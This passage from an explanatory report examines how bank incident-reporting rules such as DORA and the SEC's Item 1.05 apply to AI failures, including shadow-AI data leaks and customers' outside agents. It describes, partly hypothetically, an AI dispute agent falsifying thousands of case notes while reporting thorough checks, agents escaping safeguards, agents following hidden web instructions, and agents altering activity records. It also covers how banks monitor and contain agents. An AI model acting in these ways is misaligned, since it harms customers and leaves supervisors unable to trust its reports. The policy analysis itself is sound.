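For a firm under DORA, the best argument for classifying this as an incident would rest on the broader payment-related definition. One confused customer would fall far below the reporting thresholds. But the public record contains only one complaint, and only PayPal could know how many other customers saw a similar message. If 120,000 people had received one on the same morning, the number of affected clients would meet one of DORA's criteria, and the complaints could well meet another.

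In late 2025, a bank in Taipei wrongly froze a customer's account because of an error in the AI system it used to detect suspicious transactions. The customer protested by making 50 small withdrawals at the counter, according to the OECD's *Bank AI System Error Locks Customer Account, Triggers Public Backlash in Taiwan* (2025). The entry's summary is AI-generated and does not specify the technology, but banks normally use statistical models for this work.

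A fraud detector that never froze an innocent customer's account would probably miss a lot of fraud. A bank accepts some false alarms when it approves such a system, so one wrongly frozen account is an expected error and not a sign that the system is pursuing the wrong goal. The customer still loses access to their money, which could be serious if rent is due. A supervisor would have more reason for concern if the false alarm rate suddenly tripled, or if most false alarms affected one group of customers.

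Both cases became public because a customer complained, and customers can complain only about errors they can see. PayPal's customer knew about her own transactions, and the customer in Taipei could see that the account was frozen. A customer has much less reason to complain when an agent closes their dispute with a convincing account of a thorough check.

### The bank that reported an AI tool

Only one of the seven cases has a public incident report from the firm itself. On 5 May 2026, Community Bank in Pennsylvania learned that someone had processed customers' private information, including names, social security numbers and dates of birth, in an AI application the bank had not approved. Its parent company, CB Financial Services, decided on 7 May that the incident was material and told investors on 11 May in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). The rule allows four business days after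 that decision, and the company took two.

The AI application does not seem to have malfunctioned. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, presumes that an employee used it to save time. Lawyers and security staff call this "shadow AI", the use of AI tools without the employer's approval. The newsletter AI Pulse Daily Brief summarises a June report in American Banker, apparently about the same bank. According to the summary, an employee uploaded the data, and the bank reached the AI vendor before the data could be used to improve the tool. That may have limited the harm, but the data had already lost their confidentiality when an unapproved company's system received them.

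CB Financial Services stated in its filing that the incident had not disrupted the bank's operations, its payment systems or customers' access to their accounts, and that it expected no material effect on its finances. It still judged the incident material because of the volume and sensitivity of the data. WSGR Data Advisor describes the filing as the first under Item 1.05 to result from unauthorised use of an AI tool rather than an outside attack.

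The 36-hour rule for US banks probably did not require a notice, because the bank's business continued normally. The company had contacted its banking regulators anyway, and customer data laws required other notifications. But the public learned of the incident from a disclosure under the SEC's rule for investors, which the securities industry has asked the SEC to rescind.

A European bank in the same position would have a personal data breach under the GDPR and an ICT-related incident under DORA. Whether the incident counted as major would depend on facts that Community Bank has not published, including the number of customers affected. The data loss would probably meet one criterion for a major incident, and the cost of lawyers, security advisers and notification letters could easily exceed €100,000, which would meet another.

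WSGR Data Advisor reports that several law firms that represent plaintiffs publicly announced investigations after the disclosure, and it expects lawyers to argue that poor AI governance is itself a failure of security. Such announcements would give a bank that had discovered a deceptive agent another reason to read the definition of an incident narrowly.

This case differs sharply from that of the dispute agent. An employee pasted data into a chat window, the model apparently behaved as its developer intended, and a public filing followed within a week. An agent that falsified 14,000 customers' files would probably not lead to such a filing, because investors would be unlikely to consider the falsification material. The incident rules have been applied to leaked social security numbers for decades, but almost never to false case notes.

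Researchers prevented a different kind of leak in August 2026. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a flaw in the AI chatbot of the researchers' own bank that could have let an attacker take over a customer's banking session. The flaw was fixed quickly after they reported it. This near miss came from an ordinary software weakness, and the bank would not normally have to file an incident report unless it found that somebody had already used the flaw.

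### Outside agents in customers' accounts

Banks also have to deal with AI agents they did not deploy. In October 2026, the Axios article *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that major US banks were detecting unauthorised agents inside customers' accounts. In most cases, the customer had given an agent their login details and permission to use the account, which most banks' rules forbid. Some banks had also tracked agents that contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions.

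This is the closest any public reporting comes to describing misaligned agents operating inside banks, and it rests on anonymous sources. Mills does not say how many accounts or how much money was involved, and gives no example of a customer who lost money. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", but sources told Mills that it had begun to block outside agents. Both statements could be true if the bank was acting as a precaution.

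Some later coverage makes the claim sound firmer. Daly (2026), in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, describes reported incidents of rogue agents gaining unauthorised access to accounts, but most of the access Mills describes had the customer's consent. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* is more careful and refers to "personal AI agent activity" that banks have detected.

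Banks often cannot identify an AI agent or tell why it acted. One executive told Mills that the bank struggled to distinguish one agent from another, or to work out whether a customer had authorised an agent or it had gained access on its own. Suppose an agent moves $3,000 from a customer's savings to a brokerage account. The customer may have asked for that transfer, or may have said "make my money work harder" and been surprised by the result. The agent may instead have followed a hidden instruction on a web page, or pursued a goal of its own. The bank's records would show the same login and transfer in all four cases. The evidence that would distinguish them, such as the customer's prompt and the agent's tool calls, belongs to the customer and the agent's developer.

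Under DORA, an agent's login with a customer's consent is probably not an incident. The European supervisors have excluded phishing of customers that leaves the bank's services unaffected, and a login with consent is a weaker case because it involves no fraud. The login may breach the bank's terms, but a customer's breach of contract is not a failure of the bank's security.

It is less clear whether an incident is reportable when an AI agent acts against its user's wishes. A single unwanted transfer resembles an ordinary disputed payment. But if an update to a popular assistant caused unwanted transfers for thousands of a bank's customers in one week, the bank would have a series of linked events that harmed its payment service, which fits the payment-related definition quite well. The bank might not notice the link, because its fraud team would receive each complaint separately and each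 customer would have used a genuine password. Banks could make such links easier to spot by asking everyone who disputes a payment whether they use an AI assistant, and which one.

AI laws do not help much here. The EU AI Act does not treat a person who uses an assistant for private purposes as a deployer, and the developer would have to report only if the harm was serious. Like Hugging Face, the bank would have the clearest duty to report but would know the least about the cause.

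### Who pays, and what the bank counts

JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley have restricted or blocked outside agents, according to Daly. Mills adds that most banks let agents view accounts but not act on them, or are moving towards this. Read-only access would prevent unwanted transfers, but an agent could still pass on what it had read.

Colliander (2026) reports in *Bankerna* that new Wells Fargo terms from 24 November made customers responsible for what their AI agents do in their accounts, even when the agents make mistakes. Other large US banks have warned customers that they could be liable too (Michelle, *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes*, 2026). Regulators have reportedly begun to look at whether such policies are fair (PYMNTS, *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies*, 2026).

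The banks have a reasonable argument, since they didn't choose the agent and can't inspect it. But if a bank's terms treat everything an agent does as the customer's own instruction, the bank will record an unwanted transfer as an ordinary authorised payment. It pays no compensation, so the event adds little to the costs it counts under DORA, and the bank may never record an incident. The UK test is less affected because it covers harm to consumers, whoever pays.

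A better way to identify agents would make these events easier to classify. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, told Daly that an agent should be able to identify a verified person who had authorised it to do particular things within set limits. The bank could then compare a transfer with the customer's recorded permission, much as it would compare its own agent's actions with its system prompt. It could show that the customer's agent had exceeded its authority without establishing why. Such credentials are some way off in the US, where the federal government has left digital identity to the states.

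### Supervisors' questions

Supervisors have not waited for incident reports to question banks about advanced AI models. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026), a Reuters report from October 2026, described three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, asking banks whether they used Chinese technology, whether they used agents in cyber defence and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. These details come from unnamed people familiar with the discussions.

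Direct questions can reveal problems that incident forms would not. For example, a bank that has to explain how it controls its AI agents may have to admit that nobody checks samples of their work. But banks' answers will be hard to compare while US guidance sets no common standard for agents.

The European emphasis on recovery suits a different kind of failure, such as an attacker destroying a bank's systems. Anand and colleagues report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, a person in China probably used a Chinese-made AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks. The incident rules handle outside attacks like this well. A recovery plan is less useful against an agent that has been writing false notes for weeks, because the backups contain the false notes too. The bank would first have to find out which records it could trust.

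### Banks' limits on their own agents

The Hugging Face break-in made US banks look more closely at the agents they had built. Several set up internal teams to examine their systems, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (23 November 2026). Banking and industry sources told Reuters that banks were separating agents from critical systems, restricting their credentials, limiting how long they could work and keeping test environments apart from daily operations. One source said that the break-in had discouraged banks from using the newest models.

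The News International's *S banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents* (2026), which retells the Reuters story, adds that no bank had so far been affected by such an incident. Even if that is right, it covers only agents that break out of their limits. Banks may still have had agents that stayed within their limits but did their work dishonestly, which is harder to discover.

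Banks are moving passwords and activity records out of agents' reach, partly to prevent agents from altering the evidence of what they have done. They are also studying how to detect an agent that uses an employee's credentials. A bank that could do this would discover excess access within minutes and know which employee's name was on any false entries the agent made.

Other controls mostly limit the damage. An agent limited to an hour of work at a time, or to 200 cases a day, can't harm 14,000 customers before someone restarts it. But the dispute agent averaged fewer than 800 customers a day and used only its own credentials, so tighter access controls would not have stopped it. The bank needed someone to check a sample of closed cases against the transaction records.

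Naresh Raheja, a risk specialist and former OCC official quoted by The News International, says that banks now put much more emphasis on monitoring agents after deployment, because agents can behave in ways that testing did not reveal. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional body for technology auditors, told Daly that auditors should test an agent's whole sequence of actions and not just individual steps such as an approval. He also thinks a company should reassess its controls when it updates the model, changes a prompt, connects a new tool or gives the agent a broader task, with more scrutiny for riskier changes. A change to the dispute agent's reward would call for the same reassessment.

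Banks are also reviewing "kill switches" that would disconnect a malfunctioning agent from other systems. Using one could change what a bank reports. If a bank discovers that its fraud-detection agent has been clearing alerts without reading them, it may have to debate with its lawyers whether that is an incident. If it then switches the agent off and has no replacement for three hours, it has downtime in a critical service, which clearly counts under DORA's thresholds. A bank in a hurry might report the outage and mention the unread alerts only as its cause, or leave them out of the first report.

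The banks in the Reuters story are testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, so that they can shut down an agent without stopping the service. This is better for customers, but it also removes the outage that would have forced the bank to file a report. Whether the bank tells its supervisor about the unread alerts will then depend on how it interprets the rules.
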